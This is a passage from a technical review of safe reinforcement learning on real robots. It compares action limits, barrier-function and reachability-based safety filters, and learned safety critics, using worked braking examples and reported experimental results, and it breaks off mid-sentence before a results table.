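Robot air hockey shows what happens when these assumptions hold only approximately. A seven-joint KUKA arm had to hit a puck into a goal under 21 constraints, which covered its joint angles, the table edges and the heights of its mallet, elbow and shoulder. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation, because they estimated training from scratch on the robot would take more than 100 hours. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% on the real table. They then trained the policy on the robot for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. The success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner.

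In the 100 evaluation episodes run after every 500 training episodes, the largest violation stayed close to zero. This is good evidence about the policies at each stage, but it leaves out violations during the 3,000 training episodes themselves. The closest figure is from simulation, where 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation even with an accurate model, mainly because the control loop ran at only 50 Hz and the arm did not follow commands exactly. At that rate, about three of the 3,000 episodes would contain a violation. Violations increased when the model overstated the arm's top speed, because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe.

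ATACOM can also slow learning, because a robot that comes close to a constraint has trouble moving away. In the wall example, the formula reduces the hand's speed to 5% of the command at 1 mm from the wall, even when the command is to retreat. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a variant called ATACOM-DC, which cancels the drift and then calculates whether the sampled action would bring the robot closer to each constraint. It ignores the constraints that the robot would move away from and applies the usual formula to the rest, so the hand can retreat from the wall at full speed.

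In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs per experiment, the variant learned faster than the original. It had similar or fewer violations overall, but more in the first stage of training. In the KUKA task, faster strokes caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller. Magliano and colleagues leave learning from scratch on a real robot to future work, so the variant's safety during on-robot training is untested.

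### What tight limits cost

The narrow joint range that made learning possible on the A1 also limits how well a robot can eventually walk. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) measured this in *Grow Your Limits* on a similar robot, the Unitree Go1, with about 80 minutes of on-robot training per method. With a fixed range, the robot learned quickly at first but levelled off at an average speed of 0.44 m/s, compared with 0.62 m/s when the range widened during training. Training with no limit was impossible because the robot's movements were too violent to collect even a little data.

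Their method, APRL, allows actions outside the current range $\epsilon$ but penalizes them. The policy update maximizes

$$Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_i\max\big(0,\ |a_i|-\epsilon\big),$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward and $\sigma=10$. A second network predicts the robot's next state. The range grows steadily while the predictions are good and shrinks by 10% when the error passes a threshold, for instance because the ground has changed. In simulation, strict clipping at the same moving limits led to more falls than the penalty did, so a hard limit is not automatically the safer choice. Smith, Cao and Levine are clear that their method reduces falls but does not aim to prevent all of them.

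A restrictive action space can also behave differently on hardware. Bohlinger and colleagues compared joint targets with a gait generator, which produces a steady trot on the spot and lets the policy add only limited offsets to the position of each foot. The generator caused no falls at all in simulation. On the real robot, a 12 kg machine called HoneyBadger, it did much worse than joint targets on this measure:

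| Task on the real robot | Falls with joint targets | Falls with gait generator | Speed with joint targets | Speed with gait generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, office floor | 15 | 38 | 0.85 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Forwards, cobblestones | 19 | 39 | 0.25 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| All directions, cobblestones | 6 | 43 | learned only to stand | 0.25 m/s forwards, 0.15 m/s sideways |

The generator often moved the legs close to their joint limits, which triggered a safety stop and led to what Bohlinger and colleagues call unnecessary falls. The foot and joint limits were each reasonable, but the foot limits still allowed leg positions too close to the joint limits. The low count of six falls in the last row is also misleading, because that robot never learned to walk in the requested directions.

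Limits can prevent a robot from completing its task. In a simple simulated obstacle course, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues varied how strongly ATACOM slows the robot near constraints. The robot never hit the obstacle during training, but at the most cautious setting it failed to reach its target in the time allowed. Constraints do not always slow learning, however. In the KUKA air-hockey task, Magliano and colleagues found that an ordinary algorithm without constraints could not learn at all.

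### Harm within the limits

Actions that each stay within a step-size limit can still add up to an unsafe state. An arm that moves at most 5 mm per action can knock over a vase 10 cm away after 20 actions. A workspace box prevents this only if the designers knew where the vase would be.

Walking robots have the same problem, since a sequence of permitted joint angles can still make them fall. In early experiments with the A1, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine rewarded speed in the direction the robot's body was facing. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because once its body tipped forwards, falling counted as speed in that direction. The joint limits did not prevent this, and the researchers had to change the reward to count only horizontal speed.

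Even ATACOM accounts for only one moment at a time. In a simulated test with ten moving obstacles, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues gave the robot each obstacle's exact velocity. When the obstacles followed fixed paths and could move as fast as the robot, it reached its target without a collision in only 90% of episodes. In the rest, several obstacles closed in together until no safe command was left. To avoid this, the robot would have had to turn away earlier, while every constraint still held.

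A force cap protects only objects that can withstand the capped force. If a connector pin bends at 2 newtons, a 10-newton cap does not protect it, and a 2-newton cap may be too low to push the connector in. A force within the cap can also cause harm indirectly. For example, a steady push of 3 newtons may be enough to slide a glass off the table.

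## Filters that correct actions using a model

ATACOM can leave a robot with no safe command because it accounts for only the present moment. A model-based safety filter is designed to intervene earlier. The policy proposes an action, a model predicts the state that would follow, and the filter checks whether the robot could still stay safe from there. If so, the robot executes the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the action only as much as needed or hands control to a backup controller.

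The check has to look beyond the next state, because a crash may become unavoidable well before a fast robot touches anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "point of no return" for the point after which no action can prevent a violation.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a cart is $d$ metres from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it by at most $b=4$ m/s², so it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, which is 0.5 m at 2 m/s. The spare distance is

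$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The cart passes the point of no return when $h$ falls below zero.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing such a function from a model of the robot. The designers supply a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in every failure state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the central equation as

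$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state according to the model. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. For the cart, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall, the best action is full braking, and with short time steps $V$ is equal to $h$. The simplest filter leaves the policy alone while $V$ of the predicted next state is positive, and otherwise commands the action that maximizes $V$.

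The standard method solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 values per quantity, the cart needs 10,000 grid cells, but a seven-joint arm, with seven angles and seven speeds, needs $10^{28}$. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method scales poorly and usually runs offline, but uses it to repair an approximate safety function while the robot operates.

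With a control barrier function, the designers choose $h$ themselves and limit how fast it may fall. The filter solves

$$\min_a\ \|a-a_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha\,h(s),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the policy's proposal and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. At $h=0$ the condition forbids any further decrease. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is a squared distance and the constraints are linear in the action.

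For the cart, where $a$ is the acceleration towards the wall, the constraint becomes

$$a\le b\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big).$$

Let $\alpha=5$ per second, and suppose the policy asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s² while the cart moves at 2 m/s. At 1.5 m from the wall, the limit is 6 m/s², so the request passes. At 0.8 m, the limit is −1 m/s², so the cart brakes gently. At 0.5 m, the limit is −4 m/s², which is full braking. With a single constraint, this formula replaces the solver. For fast control loops, *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a closed-form solution for such filters.

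A badly chosen barrier can demand the impossible. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, keep joints within their position limits with a standard rule that, in its fastest setting, would require of the cart

$$a\le-\lambda v+\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,d .$$

With $\lambda=10$ per second, a cart 0.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², almost twice what its brakes can deliver. If the program also includes the brake limit, it has no solution, and Muraccioli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds in that case. The filter must still output an action. *FAITH* (2026), which learns its safety function without a model, picks the action with the least predicted harm, so that a humanoid pushed too hard falls away from a person.

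Predictive safety filters search for a whole plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, check each proposed input against a safety policy that the filter keeps updating. In its basic form, the problem at each step is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\|a_0-a_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\quad s_k\in S_{\text{safe}},\quad s_N\in S_{\text{end}} .$$

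The plan must end in a set $S_{\text{end}}$ of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, for example by standing still short of the wall. The robot executes only $a_0$ and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which is still safe if the model is exact.

With decisions every 0.1 seconds, the predictive filter would let the cart at 0.8 m accelerate at up to about 1.7 m/s², because the cart could still stop in time afterwards. The barrier filter already makes the cart brake at that position. The predictive filter gives the policy more freedom, but it has to solve a larger problem at every step and lets the cart get closer to the point where it can no longer stop in time.

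### When the brakes are 20% weaker

All three constructions depend on $b$. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 80% of every command, so that the cart can decelerate at no more than 3.2 m/s². It now needs 0.625 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter based on $V$ still doesn't start braking until the cart is 0.5 m from the wall, so the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

The barrier filter intervenes sooner, but the cart can still hit the wall. If it starts 0.8 m away at 2 m/s and the policy keeps pushing forwards, it hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. The filter brakes harder as $h$ shrinks, but by the time it commands full braking, the true stopping distance is longer than the distance left.

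Using $b=3.2$ in the filter restores the guarantee for any brakes at least that strong, but a cart with good brakes then has to start full braking 12.5 cm earlier at this speed. A designer who is unsure about several quantities has to add such a margin for each, which leaves the policy less room to explore.

Muraccioli and colleagues calculate how far a small error can push a robot past its limits. Let $h$ be the difference between a joint's speed limit and its actual speed, and suppose that model error changes the joint's acceleration by at most $\delta$. Then

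$$h(t)\ \ge\ h(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}-\frac{\delta}{\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

The joint can therefore exceed its speed limit by up to $\delta/\lambda$. With an error of $\delta=2$ rad/s² and $\lambda=10$ per second, that is 0.2 rad/s. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this excess but makes the filter act later and brake harder.

Their hardware results fit this analysis. The filter allowed no violations in simulation, where the model was nearly exact. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid it reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and on a Kinova arm it eliminated them. These were deployment tests, and an exploring policy would probably test the filter harder because its random actions push the robot into states where nobody has checked the model.

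### Filters on robots that are still learning

A fixed margin has to cover the model's worst error anywhere, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a statistical check on incoming data. As data accumulates, the framework relaxes overly cautious limits and validates its guarantees against the robot's real behaviour. It works with any learning algorithm because all it needs from the algorithm is the proposed action.

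Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) used a related idea for on-robot training in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Their filter starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the model does not match the robot's behaviour. The cart, for example, would brake earlier on floor where braking had proved weak. They trained a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, and report safe learning with minimal human intervention.

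This is direct evidence about safe exploration, but from an easy case. A few numbers describe the motion of a small wheeled robot, so reachability is practical to compute, and the robot can usually make itself safe by stopping. Minimal intervention also measures human effort rather than the number of collisions.

Before training, Schäfer and colleagues use a predictive controller to compute which combinations of state and action keep the constraints satisfiable. During training, the filter replaces any action outside this feasible set with a safe one from inside it. The control loop therefore does not have to solve the planning problem, which can take too long at high control rates.

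They trained a policy on a physical testbed with a single moving joint and report successful exploration and stable convergence. The guarantee is strict as long as the mathematical model is correct. A feasible set computed for the cart with $b=4$ would include actions that send a cart with worn brakes into the wall, and the filter would always allow them. The testbed also doesn't test how the method scales, since one joint has only an angle and a speed.

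A model can also discourage unsafe actions without blocking them. In *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber used a physics model to predict short trajectories during training and penalized the policy for predicted violations. On a simulated one-joint helicopter, the penalty substantially reduced violations but did not rule them out.

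### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter changes the data from which the policy learns. At 0.8 m from the wall, the barrier filter replaces requested accelerations of 1 m/s² and 5 m/s² with the same gentle braking. Both requests then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to choose the smaller one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection* explains that, during training, designers can either treat the filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a differentiable layer so that the policy update accounts for the correction. Oh and Nguyen (2025) note that hard safety constraints during training often interfere with learning and limit final performance. They propose training the policy in an environment where every action passes through the filter, and keeping the filter in place after training.

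Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted a policy that stays safe once the filter is gone. They filter actions during training with a control barrier function and also penalize the policy whenever the filter has to correct it. They tested the two parts separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Over 1,000 random layouts, the success rates were as follows:

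| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected its unsafe actions before the robot could carry them out, so the policy had not learned to stop proposing them. A good safety record during filtered training is therefore poor evidence that the policy will be safe without the filter.

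Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, using 4,096 copies in parallel. They transferred the finished policy to the real G1 without further learning, so the evidence that *CBF-RL* makes exploration safer comes only from simulation. The real robot also ran without a filter, because noisy state estimates make filters hard to use on it. It steered around obstacles even when the operator's commands directed it toward them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which an ordinary policy clipped the steps and stumbled.

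The barrier for the obstacle task also greatly simplifies the robot, treating the G1 as a disc whose velocity the controller can choose freely. $h$ is the gap between this disc and the nearest obstacle. The filter therefore needs little computation, but $h$ contains no information about balance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of barrier conditions, which constrain only the immediate change in $h$ and can miss failures that develop over several steps, such as a fall after a push.

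### Filters that learn their model

For many robots nobody can write down an accurate model, so some filters learn one from data. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter whose statistical model gives a confidence interval for each predicted trajectory. The filter accepts a plan only if the whole interval stays safe and ends in a known safe set. This formally guarantees safety with high probability throughout learning, provided that the intervals are reliable. The paper demonstrates the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, both much simpler than a robot arm.

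Neural networks can model more complex robots, but their uncertainty estimates come with weaker guarantees. Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) trains several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and plans a trajectory with a safety margin around it. The method needs only recorded data from a safe controller. Gronauer and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than comparable methods, a weaker claim than Koller and colleagues make.

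Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learns the filter as well as the model. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, and then repeats these steps:

1. An ensemble learns to predict the next state. Where its predictions are too uncertain, the method treats the model as unreliable.
2. A second network learns to act as the filter, using only trajectories generated by the model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in states that are both safe and well predicted, and a large penalty for leaving them.
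3. The task policy trains in the real environment, with the filter correcting its actions.
4. The new data improve the model, which enlarges the region where the filter lets the policy move.

For each state, the filter network outputs a linear limit on the actions, $w^\top a\ge b_0$, and the robot executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies it. For a cart, this is an upper or lower limit on acceleration, as in the worked example. An extra term in the training objective rewards looser limits, since otherwise the network could stay safe by blocking nearly every action.

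Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR only in simulation, on a cart with a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. With 10 random seeds per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, and at most one failure in the cart task. It performed the tasks as well as or better than the other safe methods, but worse than a method that ignored safety. The well-predicted region changed substantially during training on the walker, but less than in the cart task. Eisele and colleagues consider the method limited in how efficiently it can expand this region in high-dimensional tasks.

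The guarantee is also narrower than that of classical reachability. The filter is designed to avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps, because the task's random disturbances are unbounded. The failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which would also have to be done safely on a real robot.

Latent safety filters work directly from camera images. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a Franka arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Because no practical equation describes how sweets slide around in a soft bag, they recorded 1,300 trajectories, made up of 1,000 random motions, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with one. A world model learned to compress the images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene, and to predict how actions change it. A classifier trained on human-labeled images supplied the margin $\ell$.

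The filter then solves an approximate version of the reachability equation using only the world model's predictions, so this step causes no further spills. On the robot, it predicts the next latent state 15 times a second and takes over if the value is 0.3 or lower. The threshold is above zero to allow for delay and numerical error.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how often this approach fails in a simulated driving task with a known exact solution. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller always avoids the obstacle. The controller learned from images avoided it from 240 of them. Another learned controller, which received the true state and dynamics, avoided it from 246, so some of the failures come from learning $V$ and not from the images.

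The test on the real arm also applied the filter at deployment, to a policy that had learned an unsafe way of lifting the bag. Without the filter, the policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the Skittles. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one Skittle fell out.

The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed on bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene but could not prevent the spill. The researchers suspect that the filter recognized the new bags as similar but predicted their motion wrongly, much like a cart filter with the wrong braking strength. Gaps in the data can make a learned filter too strict as well as too permissive. In the driving task, a world model that had never seen a right turn made the filter treat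 every state that required one as bound to end in failure.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show such a filter what to avoid by giving it an image while the robot is running, so a new constraint does not require a new filter. It still depends on the same kind of world model. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. They also note that a filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Collecting 150 failures is practical when each one is a spilled bag of sweets, but not when each one is a collision with a person.

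## Safety critics learned from failure data

A safety critic is a network that estimates the risk of a later safety violation directly from the current state and the proposed action. It learns from records of past attempts, some of which ended in failure, so nobody has to write equations for the robot's motion. Unlike the filter for the bag of Skittles, it doesn't have to predict the scene that would follow each action before assessing the danger.

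### From failure labels to a risk estimate

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, describe a critic called SQRL, on which several later ones build. Let $c_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let every episode end at its first violation. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{k}\,c_{t+k}\ \Big|\ s_t,a_t\Big].$$

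Here the robot takes action $a_t$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. A violation certain to happen $k$ steps from now gives a value of $\gamma^k$, and one with probability $p$ gives $p\gamma^k$.

The sum is known only when the episode is over, but the value at one step follows from the value at the next:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

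This is a Bellman update, the same recursion that reinforcement learning uses for future reward. The factor $(1-c_t)$ makes a violation an end state, so nothing afterwards adds to the value. Without it, an arm that stayed in a keep-out zone for 20 steps could add up to 20 to the value, which would then no longer be a probability.

Suppose an arm bends a connector pin at step 50 and the discount is 0.95. The critic's target for step 50 is 1. Training then moves its estimate for step 49 towards 0.95, for step 48 towards 0.90 and eventually for step 40 towards 0.60. Each update moves the failure signal back by only one step, so the critic needs many passes over the data. If half the attempts that looked the same at step 40 ended without failure, the estimate for that step settles near 0.30.

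Designers then choose a threshold, and the robot does not execute an action whose estimated risk exceeds it. In SQRL, the robot samples several actions from the task policy, discards those above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those to which the policy gives higher probability. If every sample is above the threshold, it takes the least risky one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same estimate to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over.

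### How early a critic reacts

Discounting limits how far ahead the critic can block an action. If a violation is certain in $k$ steps, the critic blocks the action only when $\gamma^k$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, which means

$$k\le\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.65, $k$ is at most 8. A robot that takes ten steps per second therefore gets a warning of 0.8 seconds, even if the critic is perfect and the failure is certain. That is enough for a slow arm to stop, but possibly too late for a walking robot that has started to tip over. Other settings give very different warning times at the same speed:

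| Discount | Threshold | Warning if the violation is certain | Warning if its probability is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 3.1 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 4.2 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 16.0 s | 13.7 s |

A threshold of 0.65 still allows an action with a 60% chance of causing a violation at the next step. A low threshold would block it. But early in training, when the robot fails often, a critic with the settings in the last row could block nearly every action.

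In a simulated navigation task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took a long detour around two lava pits when the threshold was 0.05, but crossed the narrow bridge between them when it was 0.2. They recommend tuning the threshold and the discount before the real task begins, because testing thresholds on the real task would be unsafe.

### The policy behind the estimate

The Bellman update averages over the actions that the policy $\pi$ takes next, so the risk estimate is specific to that policy. For example, when a USB plug touches the socket at a slight angle, the risk might be 0.9 if the policy tends to keep pushing and 0.1 if it tends to back off, even if the plug's position and the next command are the same. A critic trained on data from the policy that keeps pushing will still predict high risk after the arm has learned to back off.

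Srinivasan and colleagues train the safety critic on recent episodes in which the critic itself had already filtered the actions. If they used everything the robot had ever done, the data would include the random actions from the start of training, and even a careful action would look dangerous because a reckless one came after it. The critic is trained in a pre-training phase on an easier or less dangerous version of the task, where failures are tolerable. During this phase, the robot deliberately picks actions just below the critic's threshold for rejecting an action, since those are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The critic then filters actions while the policy learns the target task.

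Collecting only safe behaviour leaves a critic with little data on the actions it has to assess. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained on a cautious safety policy's data learns mainly how that policy fares. The data rarely includes actions a task policy would propose, such as dragging a bag along the table.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold throughout training on the target task, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the pre-training data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Every state that is not yet a violation must also have a safe way out, which is not true when a cart has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

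Their experiments, which don't rely on these assumptions, were all in simulation. A Minitaur robot pre-trained to run at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of episodes during learning, roughly a third as often as without a critic. With a critic, a robotic hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but ended up worse at the task than without one.

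### Overestimating risk on purpose

Learned safety critics inherently tend to be too optimistic, which lets a robot break things, though too much pessimism slows it down. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes this optimism to training that favours actions with a low estimated cost, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low.

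Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.3, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.2 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.25. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 0.2. The Bellman update then passes this underestimate back to earlier steps. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of many methods that reuse old data to this underestimation.

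*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* counters the bias by pushing the estimates up. Its critic minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q-B)^2\big],$$

where $B$ is the ordinary Bellman target. The second part fits the critic to the data as usual. The first part raises the risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the risk of actions already in the data. If the critic were a table with one entry per state and action, the minimum would be at

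$$Q(s,a)=B(s,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Let $\alpha=0.05$. An action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up only 10% of the data gets a surcharge of 0.2. An action that is equally common in both gets none.

The formula slightly lowers the risk estimate for an action that is rarer in the policy than in the data, so that estimate may be too low. Only the average risk over the policy's own choices is sure to be overestimated. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) makes the same criticism. It also found that, on a simple system with one position and one speed, an SQRL-type critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

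Choosing actions with the conservative critic may bring back some of the bias. In practice, the robot samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not any of them is below the threshold. Taking the minimum of 100 noisy estimates is an extreme case of the selection effect described above, so the amount added to the risk estimates has to be large enough to offset it.

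On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the conservative critic reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, there were still quite a few failures, mostly early on, when the critic was inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. At ten steps per second, those episodes would take up to seven hours on a real robot, and safe exploration is meant to prevent the failures that happen in that time.

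### Too few failures to learn from

A safety critic needs examples of failure, which accumulate slowly even on a robot that makes frequent mistakes. In one set of experiments by Shithil and Liu, an arm with an SQRL-style critic had about 35 unsafe events in three hours. At ten steps per second, that is one event in roughly 3,000 steps. If a critic trained on batches of 256 steps drawn at random from such a session, only about one batch in 12 would contain the start of a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that a failure classifier also became less accurate when its training data contained fewer trajectories that could enter unsafe regions.

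Failure data becomes even scarcer once the critic starts preventing failures. If the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the robot tries it, fails and corrects the estimate. But the robot never tries actions that the critic wrongly rates as dangerous, so it collects no data to correct those mistakes. Over time, the critic's errors therefore tend to be false alarms, which can permanently keep the robot from useful behaviour.

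As the policy improves, recent data contain almost no failures, and a critic trained on them may forget what it has learned and drift towards rating everything as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* keeps unsafe episodes in a separate memory and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it.

Another remedy is to produce failures deliberately. Li and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes per task steering their Franka arm by hand into failures it would probably encounter on its own. As with the spilled Skittles, this is practical only when failures have minor consequences.

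### Adding a measure of uncertainty

A low risk estimate can mean that many similar attempts ended without failure or that the critic's training data contains almost no similar attempts. SQRL cannot distinguish the two cases because it outputs a single number. Shithil and Liu's method, SEVI, also estimates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

Their critic first converts the Bellman target into log-odds, so that it can take any value. For each state and action, it then outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a probability distribution over that value. The risk and the epistemic uncertainty are

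$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ works roughly like a count of the observations behind the estimate. With $m=-2$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the risk is 0.12 whatever the value of $\nu$, but the uncertainty is 0.1 if $\nu=10$ and 1 if $\nu=1$. On the USB task, SEVI hands control to a recovery policy when the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, so it would let the arm carry out the action if $\nu=10$ but hand over control if $\nu=1$. SEVI runs two copies of the critic and uses the higher of their two risks and the higher of their two uncertainties.

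This approach is called evidential learning. The training loss includes an extra penalty of $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$, where $z$ is the target in log-odds, so the penalty for a wrong prediction is larger if the network has assigned it strong evidence. But the penalty applies only to situations in the training data and doesn't force the uncertainty to rise elsewhere, so tests are needed to check that it rises where it should.

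Shithil and Liu tested whether safety critics become less uncertain when trained on more failures. They chose a spot on a motherboard where a robot arm tended to get stuck between two video ports, trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failed attempts there, and evaluated them on 50 others. The uncertainty fell consistently as the training set grew. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one spot and a kind of failure that even the smallest training set contained.

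### Three-hour sessions on a real arm

The main experiment was on-robot training. A Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a motherboard without entering keep-out regions or pressing too hard. Each of six methods trained in three separate three-hour sessions, which makes nine hours per method. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events over the whole of each session and then tested the final policy in 50 attempts. The averages per session were:

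| Method | Unsafe events in training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety critic | 56 | 71% |
| SAC, a standard learner, no safety critic | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and its thresholds. The evidential critic with only a risk threshold did about as well as the SQRL-style critic. Nearly all the improvement came from the uncertainty threshold. Neither critic that used risk alone was clearly better than a simple penalty, because the counts varied by three to six events between sessions.

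The result also held for two recovery motions. The uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the arm recovered by backing away from a collision, and from 33 to 15 when it recovered by freeing itself from a stuck position. In simulation, the benefit varied. On a block-stacking puzzle, SEVI had 154 unsafe events, compared with 220 for the SQRL-style critic. The difference was smaller on a task of carrying a nut to a peg, with 310 compared with 358, perhaps because failures could occur during the grasp, on the way or at the peg.

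Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still an average of one every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations. The count also does not show how severe the remaining events were.

The method also needed a lot of human preparation. People supplied 50 successful demonstrations of the task and 200 demonstrations of recovery. They also reviewed failed attempts on the real arm and marked the first step where each went wrong, and the critic treated every later step as unsafe. Setting the two thresholds took another 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL, so the 50 failures used for the thresholds alone outnumber the events avoided in the first session. Those failures should be included in the method's total, although deliberate failures under human control may well be gentler than accidental ones.

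Shithil and Liu also tested shifting both thresholds by 20%, which changed final success on the USB task by less than 5%. They do not report the effect on unsafe events, which matters more for a safety threshold.

The three sessions used the same task setup, so the low count applies to a workspace the critic already knew. In the separate test with distracting objects and rearranged cables, where SEVI's detection rate dropped, the alternatives did no better:

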